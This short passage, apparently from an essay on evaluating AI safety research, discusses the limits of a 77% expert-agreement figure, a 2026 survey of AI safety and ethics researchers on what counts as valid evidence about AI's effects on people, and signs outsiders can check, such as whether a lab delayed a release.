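Ten researchers are a small sample, and a finished study would give them more information than a proposal does. However, the 77% applies only to pairs in which a confident researcher thought one proposal was clearly better, so experts would probably agree less often about safety research in general. They might also disagree more if they came from a wider range of fields. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The researchers broadly agreed that the field needs more evidence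 of how AI affects people, but not on which ways of studying people produce valid evidence. Those with a technical background tended to value studies of people less.

An outsider who asks only one expert whether a lab's research is useful may learn more about the expert's field than about the lab. Outsiders can more easily find out whether the lab delayed a release or let someone else repeat its tests.
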